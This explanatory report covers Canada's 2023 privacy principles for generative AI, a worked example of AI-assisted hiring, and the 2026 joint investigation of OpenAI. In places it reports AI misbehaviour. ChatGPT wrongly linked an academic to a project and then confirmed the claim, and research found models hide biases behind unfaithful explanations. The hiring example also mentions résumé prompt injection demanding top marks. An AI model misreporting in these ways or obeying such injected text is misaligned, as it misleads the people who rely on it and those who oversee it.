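# Canadian privacy commissioners' 2023 principles for generative AI

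## What are the Principles, who issued them and what legal force do they have?

The *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) are guidelines on how Canadian privacy law applies to generative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that produce text, images, computer code, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. The federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), issued them jointly with the privacy regulators of the provinces and territories. Philippe Dufresne, who heads the OPC, announced them in Ottawa on 7 December 2023, at the opening of a symposium on privacy and generative AI. According to the OPC's news release, *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use* (2023), the symposium ran alongside the 72nd meeting of the Berlin Group, an international working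 group on data protection.

Specialists from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta contributed to the text. In the office's *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for the responsible development and use* (2023), Commissioner Diane McLeod called the Principles "high level" and said the intended readers included some of the province's universities. She referred smaller organizations, which mostly buy AI products from vendors, to a separate, simpler guide.

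The commissioners arrange their advice under nine headings, from legal authority to security safeguards, and divide much of it between two roles. Developers and providers build or train a generative AI system or put it on the market. Organizations using generative AI use such a system in their own activities, for example as a customer chatbot or an aid to internal decisions. A company that further trains someone else's model on its own data counts as a user. One organization can hold both roles at once.

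### How personal information enters a generative model

A developer usually makes a text model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage from a vast collection of text, much of it scraped (collected automatically) from websites. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, such as example answers, people's ratings of earlier answers, or one company's records.

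Personal information enters at both stages of training. Web pages contain biographies, news reports, forum posts and family photographs, and a fine-tuning set may contain users' past conversations or customer files. Once the system is in service, people also type details about themselves and others into prompts. A model may reproduce personal information from its training data or generate a plausible but false statement about a real person.

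The Principles treat an inference that a generative AI system makes about an identifiable person as a new collection of personal information, for which the organization needs legal authority. An employer who asks a chatbot to assess a job applicant has therefore collected information about the applicant, even if the answer is a guess that could change if the employer asked again.

### Which laws apply, and what each regulator can do

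Canada has no single privacy law. The main federal privacy law for business is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA), passed in 2000. It covers information about an identifiable individual that an organization collects, uses or discloses in the course of commercial activities. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own private-sector laws, which replace PIPEDA for most business within those provinces. PIPEDA still applies to banks, airlines and other federally regulated industries throughout Canada, and to personal information that crosses provincial or national borders in the course of business. A chatbot offered across the country can therefore fall under four regulators, and by the time of the Ottawa symposium all four were already investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

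Public bodies and health care come under other statutes. The federal Privacy Act covers federal institutions, while the provinces and territories legislate for their own public bodies. In 2023, for example, Alberta's commissioner oversaw separate laws for public bodies, health information and private organizations. The Principles address all these sectors, which is one reason they are so general.

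The four private-sector regulators have very unequal powers. Dufresne can summon witnesses, compel documents and enter business premises, but an investigation under PIPEDA ends in a report of findings and recommendations. The commissioner cannot order a company to change its practices or fine it for breaking the privacy rules. Either the complainant or the commissioner must apply to the Federal Court for an order, and the commissioner needs the complainant's consent unless the commissioner began the complaint. The court may order the organization to correct its practices and publish a notice of what it has done, and may award damages. The commissioner may also negotiate a compliance agreement and ask the court to enforce it if the organization breaks it.

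Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, has much stronger powers. Under Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993, heavily amended in 2021), it can order remedial measures after an inquiry. An official it designates can impose an administrative penalty on a company of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission can also prosecute, and a court may then fine a company up to $25 million or 4% of turnover. Those limits double for a repeat offence.

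British Columbia's commissioner can issue binding orders but not administrative fines. Under the province's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2003), the commissioner may order an organization to stop collecting or using personal information unlawfully and to destroy any it collected unlawfully. The organization has 30 days to comply, though an application for judicial review suspends the order until a court decides otherwise. The Act allows fines of up to $100,000 only for listed offences, which include deceptive collection, obstructing the commissioner and disobeying an order, but not collecting information without consent.

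Alberta's commissioner can also issue orders, and organizations that commit an offence face the same maximum fine of $100,000, according to the law firm Carscallen LLP. The commissioner has used this power against Clearview AI, an American company that scrapes photographs of faces from the web and sells facial recognition to police forces. According to Mondaq's *Recent decision marks a new era for Alberta's privacy laws*, the commissioner ordered Clearview to stop operating in Alberta and delete Albertans' information, and the Court of King's Bench upheld the order on 8 May 2025.

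### Appropriate purposes, consent and public information

Under PIPEDA's appropriate purposes test, an organization may handle personal information only if a reasonable person would consider its purpose appropriate in the circumstances. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's (OPC) *Guidance on inappropriate data practices* describes the test as balancing the individual's interests against the organization's from a reasonable person's point of view. The test applies in addition to every other duty in the Act, so an organization can obtain consent and still fail it. The OPC derives its no-go zones from this test. These are uses of personal information that it generally treats as inappropriate even when people have consented. British Columbia applies the same reasonable-person standard, while Quebec's law uses the standard of a "serious and legitimate reason".

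Consent is the usual legal basis for a business to handle personal information. Express consent is stated, for instance by ticking a box. Implied consent is inferred from the circumstances. Under British Columbia's statute, a person is deemed to consent by voluntarily providing information for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable person. A customer who gives a courier an address has consented to its use for delivery, but almost certainly not for training a language model. Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if the organization can reasonably expect the people concerned to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. Quebec requires express consent before an organization uses sensitive information, such as medical or biometric data, for a new purpose or passes it to a third party.

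None of this fits scraping very well, because the scraper normally has no contact with the people whose information it takes. PIPEDA lets a business use "publicly available" information without consent, but only if the regulations also specify that information. They list only a few sources: telephone and professional directories, public registries, court records, and publications such as books, magazines and newspapers. British Columbia also relies on a prescribed list. A post on an open social media page is therefore not "publicly available" in the legal sense, even though anyone can read it.

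The Alberta court loosened that distinction in its Clearview judgment. Canadian Lawyer reports that the court accepted the commissioner's reading of the regulation, under which social media posts fell outside the exemption. But it also held that the regulation unjustifiably limited freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and it struck out the words that tied "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers. The law firm Torys (2025) calls this a successful constitutional challenge by Clearview. According to Gowling WLG, another law firm, the concern was that the old wording could catch acceptable activity, such as a search engine's indexing of web pages. "Publication" in Alberta now extends to what someone has intentionally made public.

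Clearview still lost, because the court agreed that mass scraping of faces for commercial facial recognition was not a reasonable purpose. This may be the more important half of the judgment for AI developers, since a wider exemption removes the need for consent but not the need for a reasonable purpose. The ruling applies only to Alberta's law and does not bind the federal commissioner, though Mondaq's *Alberta privacy law unconstitutional* calls it strong support for a similar challenge to PIPEDA.

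### What "should" means

Almost every item in the Principles uses the word "should". In the schedule that contains PIPEDA's main rules, that word marks a recommendation and imposes no obligation. But the commissioners warn in the introduction to the Principles that, despite the wording, many of the items "will be required for an organization to comply with applicable privacy law". They do not specify which ones are required, and this depends on the organization, its sector and its province.

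Whether each principle is legally binding therefore depends on the statute that applies. The commissioners write that consent should be valid and meaningful, which PIPEDA already requires of the businesses it covers. They also call for assessments such as the privacy impact assessment (PIA), a documented review of a system's privacy risks and of how the organization will reduce them. Quebec's Act requires businesses to carry out a PIA for any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that handles personal information. PIPEDA contains no such duty, so for businesses under that law the commissioners' call for a PIA is only advice. Dufresne (2023) said in *Remarks at the Privacy and Generative AI Symposium 2023* that he had recommended that Parliament create such a duty for high-risk activities.

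The commissioners write that the Principles do not cover every legal requirement and do not bind any later investigation or adjudication. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia adds in its own copy that the guidelines are for information only and are not a decision or finding. A company therefore cannot use compliance with the Principles as a complete defence, and a regulator must point to a breach of a statute to find against a company. Dufresne later described the document to a House of Commons committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, as a statement of the regulators' expectations, which seems accurate.

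Much of the Principles' content had international precedents. On 21 June 2023, the privacy authorities of the G7 countries called on developers to build privacy into generative AI from the design stage. On 24 August, a group of national privacy authorities published a joint statement on scraping, reminding readers that publicly accessible personal information is still subject to privacy law in most countries. In October, the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy regulators, adopted a resolution on generative AI.

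### How lawyers read the document

The first professional reactions treated the Principles as soft law that a prudent client would follow. Torys advised in *Canadian privacy regulators weigh in on how to comply with privacy laws* (2024) that the recommendations were not strict legal requirements but would probably influence later investigations. The firm found that nearly all of them had a counterpart among the ten principles in PIPEDA's schedule, which supports the commissioners' claim to be applying existing law to a new technology. Torys was less comfortable with the item on access and correction. Because developers cannot easily alter or remove one person's data inside a trained model, the firm wondered whether the requirement would in effect prohibit the use of personal information in training sets.

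Charles Morgan, who co-leads the national cyber and data group at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, saw the Principles as a claim to jurisdiction. In Canadian Lawyer's *Privacy Commissioner offers up principles for using and developing generative AI systems*, Morgan described the commissioners as "planting a stake in the ground". Parliament was then considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which could have created a separate AI regulator, and Morgan foresaw overlapping jurisdictions and inconsistent results. The Principles touch on defamation, bias and human rights as well as privacy, and Morgan called it "an open question" whether the Privacy Commissioner should assert jurisdiction over these matters. Morgan also considered the federal commissioner's enforcement powers weak, calling PIPEDA "basically a name-and-shame regime".

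The regulators answer that their authority already covered generative AI. Dufresne told the symposium that Canada's privacy laws needed modernizing but "do currently apply in this space". This is hard to dispute for the collection of personal information. PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual", without mentioning technology, so a company that scrapes names and photographs for commercial use is collecting personal information whether it is building a directory or a language model. Morgan's doubt is more persuasive for biased or defamatory outputs. These become a privacy matter mainly through the appropriate purposes test and the rules on accuracy, and as of December 2023 no Canadian regulator or court had ruled on how far either applies to generative AI.

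Not all the signatories thought existing law was sufficient. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Launch Principles for the Responsible Development and Use* (2023) warned that the province's privacy laws, which cover public bodies and holders of health information, "will likely prove inadequate" to protect the public interest. Its commissioner, Michael Harvey, had asked the provincial government to amend both laws so that AI programs would be assessed under independent supervision during development.

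### Later versions

The commissioners wrote in 2023 that they might issue more guidance as their understanding grew and investigations ended, but they do not appear to have revised the Principles since. The online copy from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) still carries the original date, and *Bridging the Gap*, a list of resources on AI oversight with entries as late as October 2025, cites the text of 7 December 2023. AI was on the agenda when Canada's regulators held their annual meeting in Ottawa in September 2026, but the OPC's *Canada's privacy and information regulators collaborate to advance transparency, privacy and accountability* (2026) announced no new edition.

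## What do the Principles ask of developers and of organizations that use generative AI?

The commissioners assign some duties to developers and providers, who control how a generative AI system works, and others to the organizations that use it. The text published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada counts a firm that refines a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) as a user. This is reasonable because the firm did not choose the original training data and often cannot inspect it. But a firm that sells its refined model to other businesses is also providing a generative AI service, so it takes on a provider's duties too.

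The table summarizes the nine headings. De-identified data lack direct identifiers such as names, and synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. In red-team testing, people who are generally not on the development team try to defeat a system's protections.

| Heading | Everyone | Developers and providers | Organizations using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal authority and consent | Document the legal authority for each use of personal information; make any consent specific and meaningful; check that third-party suppliers collected data lawfully | No separate duty | No separate duty |
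| 2. Appropriate purposes | Handle personal information only for appropriate purposes and in a legitimate manner | Build nothing for a no-go zone; red-team the system; reduce the risk of misuse | Use only tools that respect privacy law; do not re-identify people; report biased results; stop any no-go use |
| 3. Necessity and proportionality | Prefer anonymized, synthetic or de-identified data | No separate duty | Establish that the tool is necessary, effective and reliable; consider more private alternatives |
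| 4. Openness | Explain what personal information the system uses, and why; label AI outputs that could significantly affect people | Disclose known risks and any further use of prompts; publish documentation of training data | Tell people what part AI plays in decisions about them and what recourse they have |
| 5. Accountability | Assign responsibility; accept complaints; carry out impact assessments and repeat bias tests | Make outputs traceable and explainable, or admit that they are not; commission independent audits | Answer for decisions; let people challenge them; reconsider tools that nobody can explain |
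| 6. Individual access | Let people see and correct their information, including information inside a model | No separate duty | Keep adequate records of decisions |
| 7. Limiting collection, use and disclosure | Collect only what training requires; avoid new, unannounced purposes; set retention periods | Filter personal information out of training data; limit it in outputs | Treat inferences as personal information; de-identify prompts where possible |
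| 8. Accuracy | No separate duty | Use sufficiently accurate training data; be able to update the model; disclose limitations | Check inputs and outputs; consider whether known limitations rule out the use |
| 9. Safeguards | Protect information according to its sensitivity; guard against known attacks | Prevent and monitor misuse | Ensure that the organization's own data do not weaken the model's protections |

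### The more demanding duties

Much of this is ordinary privacy practice, but a few items would change how organizations work. An inference about a person counts as a collection of personal information, so a shop that asks a chatbot which of its customers are probably pregnant has collected health information about them. The shop should disclose the purpose of the inference beforehand and have a reasonable way to check the answer. The law firm McMillan's *Developing, Offering and Using Generative AI Technologies* (2024) singles out this reading of "collection" as notable because the organization then needs consent or other legal authority for the output as well as the input data.

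Organizations should also have evidence that a tool is necessary and likely to work. The commissioners say it should be "more than simply potentially useful". This standard closely follows the courts' approach to appropriate purposes under PIPEDA. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists five factors that the Federal Court set out in *Turner v. Telus*: how sensitive the information is, whether the organization has a legitimate need, whether the practice would meet that need, whether a less invasive method would work as well at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportional to the benefit. A company that adopts a chatbot because its competitors have one would struggle to satisfy at least three of these. The commissioners apply this duty only to organizations that use generative AI. They do not ask developers to show that a general-purpose model is necessary,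 although they do ask them to limit the personal information used in training.

That limit is aimed fairly directly at scraping. Developers should not collect personal information indiscriminately, even from publicly accessible web pages, just because a generative model might have many uses. The commissioners give the same warning about information that is legally "publicly available". A developer may therefore need no consent to copy an entry from a telephone directory and still have to justify copying the whole directory.

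Developers should also publish documentation of their training data, covering where the data came from, the legal authority for collecting and using them, any licensing restrictions, and how the developer filtered or altered them. The legal authority is the awkward part for a company that scraped most of its data, because the company would have to publicly state a position that a regulator or plaintiff could then challenge.

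### No-go zones, existing and emerging

The federal guidance on inappropriate data practices, which dates from 2018, has six no-go zones:

- handling personal information in a way that breaks another law, such as credit reporting legislation;
- profiling that leads to unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment contrary to human rights law;
- handling information for purposes that are known or likely to cause a person significant harm, which includes damage to reputation and loss of employment;
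- publishing personal information in order to charge people for its removal;
- requiring the passwords to people's social media accounts in order to screen employees;
- surveillance through the microphone or camera of a person's own device.

The Principles repeat the first three no-go zones for organizations using generative AI and add activities that threaten fundamental rights and freedoms. An organization whose activity falls in a no-go zone should stop it.

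The commissioners then name three "potential emerging" zones. The first is creating content for malicious purposes, such as a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) that gets past an authentication system, or an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The second is using a chatbot to deliberately nudge people into revealing personal information they would otherwise keep private. The third is generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone. In 2023 the commissioners had no rulings or policy positions to support this list.

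All three are purposes, which matters most for false statements. Someone who uses a model to fabricate a criminal record for a neighbour clearly has an inappropriate purpose. If a model generates the same false record in answer to an innocent question, its developer had no such purpose, so the case fits better under the accuracy principle.

### Vulnerable groups

Before setting out the nine principles, the commissioners ask everyone to give particular consideration to children and to groups that have historically faced discrimination. McMillan counts this as a tenth principle, but the commissioners present it as a consideration in applying the nine. Developers should check that training data does not reproduce or amplify existing biases or introduce new ones. Organizations that deploy a system may need to review its outputs further or monitor more closely for harm. The commissioners see the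 greatest risk in administrative decisions, including those where a person makes the final decision, and in settings such as health care, employment, policing, immigration, housing and access to finance.

The duty even affects what accuracy means. If a company has hired very few female engineers, its records will accurately show very few. The commissioners accept that a developer might still do better to add synthetic records of female engineers than to train on the records as they are.

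The commissioners call for "even greater privacy safeguards" for children. They reason that children may be less able to recognize or challenge biased and inaccurate information, that a model drawing on a restricted view of the world may narrow children's choices, and that children are generally less able to appreciate how a disclosure could affect them years later. The commissioners do not specify any safeguards, such as a minimum age or a default setting, so developers get little practical help on this point beyond the advice to carry out a privacy impact assessment.

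### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a Canadian bank receives thousands of applications a year for jobs in its branches. It plans to buy a language model, fine-tune it on old applications and have it score new ones. This example uses a bank because PIPEDA protects job applicants only at federally regulated employers. For other employers, provincial law applies, where there is any.

Before buying, the bank should have evidence that it needs a generative model for this job, and it should consider whether a short questionnaire about qualifications would sort the applications just as well. It should also make sure that the vendor obtained the model's training data lawfully, which it can hardly do without the vendor's help. The vendor should document its training data, warn the bank about situations in which the model tends to be wrong, disclose whether it will train on the bank's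 prompts, and have an independent auditor test the model for bias and inaccuracy. The vendor may also restrict how customers use the model. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI's policies let customers use ChatGPT to support high-stakes employment decisions, but not to automate them without human review. The bank should not rely on the vendor's assurances alone. A 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found that vendors of hiring tools often could not support their claims to have reduced bias.

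Fine-tuning gives the bank duties that the vendor cannot carry out for it. Former applicants sent in their résumés to get a job, not to train a model, so the bank must establish its legal authority for the new use. It should assess the project's privacy risks, remove names and contact details, and leave out whatever else the model does not need. If managers used to pass over people with foreign degrees, a model trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same.

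The bank should then test the finished tool, because inspecting the data will not reveal every bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced the candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in the opposite direction. Two models from the same company could differ considerably, so the bank cannot infer much about its own tool from the vendor's name or from a test of the model before fine-tuning. This method also suits a privacy regulator's purposes, because the bank can use it without collecting any real applicant's race.

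Bias tests need to cover more than names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that, across 29 models and 177 occupations, the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. These effects were weak in models that had only been pre-trained, and grew with alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. A developer who checked only the pre-training data for bias would have missed much of this. Instructing the model to be fair is not enough either. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple anti-bias prompts failed once researchers added realistic details, and that models could infer a candidate's demographic group from cues such as the college they attended.

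When the bank opens a competition, it should tell applicants that a generative AI tool will help assess them, how the tool works in general terms, what outcomes are possible and what they can do if they disagree. It should keep names out of the prompts where it can. It should also expect some applicants to try prompt injection, for instance by hiding a line in a résumé that tells the model to give it top marks. If the bank notices that the tool scores some group unfairly, and the vendor has not disclosed this limitation, the bank should notify the vendor. The vendor should have a process for updating the model.

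The commissioners write that users should not retain prompts "unless otherwise required", but they also want organizations to keep enough information for people to exercise their right of access, particularly after a decision. The sensible reading is that the bank should keep the application, the score and the material it was based on for as long as an applicant might reasonably ask for them, and then delete them.

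If the bank rejects an applicant, it cannot blame the model or the vendor, because it is accountable for the decision. It should give the applicant enough information to understand how it reached the decision and an opportunity to request human review or reconsideration, though the commissioners do not say when it may refuse such a request. The accountability duties include both this opportunity and a channel for privacy complaints, so Torys's observation that the Principles have no counterpart to PIPEDA's principle on challenging compliance is true only of the headings.

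Human review may be of little use if the reviewer has already seen the score. *Linguistic Triggers* also cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI that had racial preferences, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The bank would do better to have someone read the application before seeing the score, and to give that person the authority to overturn it.

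"Sufficient information" is also harder to provide than it sounds. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how 20 language models explained refusals under fixed rules, such as those for American public housing. In one case, a family was ineligible for two reasons, each sufficient on its own: it had too many assets and it owned a suitable home. The model truthfully cited the assets but omitted the home, so a family that acted on the explanation would have been refused again. Where several independent reasons applied, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one of them would have led to another refusal in the same way. This figure does not carry over to hiring scores, which are not fixed rules, but the bank could easily make the same mistake by telling an applicant about a missing certificate and omitting the lack of experience.

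### Where the text is hard to apply

The commissioners ask developers for a "complete account" of how a system works and a rationale for how it arrived at an output. Torys called this one of the more onerous requirements for developers, which if anything understates the difficulty. A language model will readily produce a rationale on request, but the rationale may omit what influenced the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, and on a hiring task it detected gender bias in five of seven models, always in favour of women. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations do help, on average, to predict how the models will behave, although about 7% of those from leading models were so misleading that every predictor in the test got the answer wrong.

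Under the Principles, a developer who believes that a tool's outputs are not explainable should tell users, who should then consider whether their proposed use is appropriate. Such a tool is clearly appropriate for drafting job advertisements. For rejecting applicants, a strict reading would rule out most language models, while a lenient one would leave the explainability requirement with little force. The commissioners do not indicate which reading they intend.

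Correction is technically difficult because an error that the bank can easily fix in an applicant's file or score may also have affected the model's internal numbers during training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that removing someone's data from a dataset is straightforward, but removing its influence from a trained model may require expensive retraining. Researchers have proposed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but according to the survey, the accuracy of most of them is poorly understood. Retraining is much easier for the bank, which can delete one record from a modest fine-tuning set and repeat the fine-tuning, than for its vendor, which would have to repeat a training run that may have taken months. The commissioners' wording allows some compromise, since they ask organizations to "develop processes" for correction without prescribing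 a method. The federal regulator later accepted a set of measures from OpenAI that includes blocking the information in a model's outputs.

Consent is the hardest of the three to meet. It should be as specific as possible, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot specify most of the model's eventual uses, let alone explain them to the people who appear in scraped text. The developer can license data from publishers, but must then check that the publisher had authority to disclose the personal information. It can also filter out personal information before training, but this does not address the information the filter misses or the original collection. The Principles offer no other way to meet the consent requirement. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta eventually concluded that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for its scraped data under their statutes, according to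 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

The commissioners tell users to use only tools that respect privacy law, including in their training. Taken literally, this means an employer in Vancouver should not build a screening tool on any model whose developer scraped personal information without consent, which would exclude a large part of the market. The commissioners do not seem to go that far. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* still recommends the Principles to organizations to help them use generative AI, and does not warn them to avoid models with this history.

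## What did Canadian regulators find when they investigated OpenAI?

In April 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later it closed that file and opened a broader investigation of ChatGPT with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four published their joint report on 6 May 2026 as PIPEDA Findings #2026-002. They agreed that OpenAI had broken all four privacy laws in building and releasing ChatGPT, but disagreed about whether it had since corrected the violations.

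The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The regulators did not examine OpenAI's image and video products, or what other companies built with its models. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's overview, OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so neither was in service when the regulators ruled. The regulators did consider the safeguards that OpenAI said it had added to later models.

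The evidence came from written submissions by OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees, and tests of ChatGPT that the investigators ran in the OPC's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused the regulators' request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns. Most of what the regulators knew about the training data therefore came from OpenAI, as did nearly all the evidence that the new safeguards work.

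### The seven issues

The regulators cite the Principles at four points in the joint report, on purposes, openness, access and retention, but every breach they found was of a statute. On openness, they say the Principles communicate expectations that arise from the law, which is the role the commissioners gave the document in 2023.

The table matches each issue to the nearest heading of the Principles. Quebec shared the finding except where the last column shows a difference.

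| Issue | Heading in the Principles | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Where Quebec differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Appropriate purposes; necessity; limiting collection | ChatGPT's purpose was appropriate, but the scraping was overbroad | No difference in result |
| Consent | Legal authority and consent | No valid consent for scraped data, user chats or disclosures in answers | Accepted the notice to account holders and app users; objected to the default setting |
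| Openness | Openness | Explanations of the training data were too vague | No finding |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | OpenAI had not measured the accuracy of statements about people, and warned users inadequately | No finding |
| Access, correction and deletion | Individual access | People could not fully exercise these rights | No difference in result |
| Retention | Limiting collection, use and disclosure | No adequate retention policy, and no schedule for raw scraped data | Also objected to the new policy |
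| Accountability | Accountability | OpenAI released ChatGPT before dealing with known risks | No difference in result |

The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to build ChatGPT and that the product generally worked, but they objected to the data used to train it. The pre-training data contained trillions of words, and more than 99% of it came from publicly accessible web pages. OpenAI had excluded some sites, including those with adult or pirated material and, for GPT-4, those that compile personal details. It had kept social media, discussion forums and sites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the data necessarily included medical information, opinions on sensitive subjects and information about children.

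OpenAI replied that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. The regulators took a filter that OpenAI developed later as proof that "with innovation and forethought" it could have done better at comparable cost. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, since a tool built later does not show what was feasible when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. The finding is better supported by OpenAI's use of forums and children's sites, which it could have left out. OpenAI argued, however, that models need informal conversation to learn how people write.

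The Principles say that, to be open, developers should publish the sources of their training data and their legal authority for using them. OpenAI's help page mentioned only information "publicly available" on the internet, licensed data, and material from users and trainers. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all details of how it had built the dataset. Readers might not have realized that the data could include old forum posts. But the regulators did not insist on the full documentation that the Principles describe. The OPC accepted that listing every source would be impractical and settled for a plain-language account of the main categories, including blogs and other public posts.

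In OpenAI's own tests on nine subjects, such as history and mathematics, GPT-4 was on average 70 to 80% accurate, depending on the subject, and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower. OpenAI objected that these tests did not measure the accuracy of statements about people, but admitted that it had no such measurement for either model. In one of the regulators' tests, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and confirmed the claim when asked.

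OpenAI later published results for other models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Their accuracy without web search averaged 41%. A newer model, GPT-5-Thinking, did far better on a different test, writing biographies of notable people with an error rate of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. A model may do worse on someone who appears in only a handful of web pages.

PIPEDA requires information to be only as accurate as its purpose demands, so an error may be acceptable in a wedding speech but not in an assessment of a job applicant. Quebec's rule covers only information used to make a decision about someone, and the province's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, had no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information in this way. British Columbia's regulator limited its finding to outputs that someone used for such a decision or that went to another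 organization.

Account holders could download their data, but some of the files required technical skill to read. Access to training data was much more limited. OpenAI would search it only for an identifier that it could tie to the requester, such as an email address, and otherwise would say only whether the person's name appeared. If OpenAI could not correct an error in the model, it could put the person's details on a blocklist, which stopped ChatGPT from displaying them. The regulators found this inadequate for the old models, but the OPC and Quebec accepted a combination of blocking, filtering and web search for the new ones. So, at least before those two regulators, a right of correction has not in effect banned personal information from training sets, as Torys worried it might.

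OpenAI had also released ChatGPT without a finished retention policy, and kept raw scraped data for as long as it needed to train successive models. On accountability, the regulators quoted an OpenAI cofounder who had said that the company's biggest concern before the launch was factuality, "because the model likes to fabricate things". OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but argued that the regulators should give it no weight. They treated it as evidence that OpenAI had known of the risk and launched ChatGPT anyway.

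### The dispute over implied consent

OpenAI argued that people who leave information on the open web give implied consent to its use for training, though it did not claim that anyone had expressly agreed to the scraping. It said that models need huge amounts of text and have brought great benefits. It also said that it could not identify and contact everyone mentioned in that text, but that it published its practices and let people object. It argued that the processing was not intrusive because the data were not organized by person and OpenAI was not building profiles of anyone. It urged the regulators to read the law with "flexibility, common sense, and pragmatism", a phrase from the case law.

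Guidelines shared by the OPC, British Columbia and Alberta generally require an organization to get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The three regulators found that OpenAI needed express consent for the first two reasons and had not obtained it. The scraped data contained sensitive information, and OpenAI had no specific tool at the time to detect and mask private details. People also could not reasonably have expected the use. Some had posted their information years or decades before ChatGPT existed, and someone who reviews a product or joins a forum has no obvious reason to expect a company they have never dealt with to train a model on the text.

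OpenAI's collection of information that people had posted about others was even harder to defend. OpenAI argued that it could reasonably assume unrestricted material had been lawfully published. But a person may not know that a post about them exists, let alone have agreed to it. OpenAI also suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT would have led some people to its website, where they could learn about its practices. The regulators called this speculative and noted that OpenAI would already have collected the information by then.

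The regulators accepted OpenAI's training on users' conversations as proportionate, because OpenAI used only a small subset of chats, separated them from user accounts and filtered out some identifiers. But the OPC, British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI lacked valid consent for the same practice. The findings differ because proportionality depends on how the benefit compares with the remaining risk, while implied consent depends on what users expected and how sensitive their information was. OpenAI told users about training in a notice that appeared only once, and people using ChatGPT without an account saw it only after sending their first prompt.

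OpenAI reported that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training by October 2023, but the regulators did not accept this as a sign of approval. Until April 2024, users who turned off training in their account settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators described as a deceptive design.

### Why the outcomes differ

The OPC found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI broke the law but has committed to an acceptable remedy. It decided that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for later models. The new filter should remove much of the private information, OpenAI had retired the old models, and people now know more about how companies train AI. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) said the measures would address the OPC's concerns under PIPEDA and promised continued monitoring.

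This is a practical settlement, but the argument from public awareness does not fully cover old posts. Someone who understands in 2026 how a chatbot learns may not have understood it when writing a forum post in 2012, as the OPC itself reasoned about the old models. The OPC concedes that future training data will probably still include old posts and posts by third parties, and relies on the filter to keep their number small. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on a tool it knows mainly from OpenAI's own evaluations.

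British Columbia and Alberta could not follow the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) because their statutes specify when consent can be inferred. British Columbia's "obvious purpose" rule covers only information that people voluntarily give to the organization itself. Otherwise, the organization must notify them and offer a reasonable chance to decline. Alberta's rules are similar. People whose posts OpenAI scraped had given them to a website or to their friends, and OpenAI had not shown that it had notified them. Better filtering and growing public familiarity with AI cannot make up for this. The OPC's *Backgrounder* therefore lists the complaint as unresolved in both provinces.

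In the joint report, the two commissioners declined to rule on models they had not examined. But in its public summary, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia wrote that OpenAI would remain in breach even if it carried out every recommendation, because the Act is "fundamentally incompatible with how large language models work". Its commissioner, Michael Harvey, who held the equivalent post in Newfoundland and Labrador when the Principles came out, urged the provincial government in a letter to start reforming the law.

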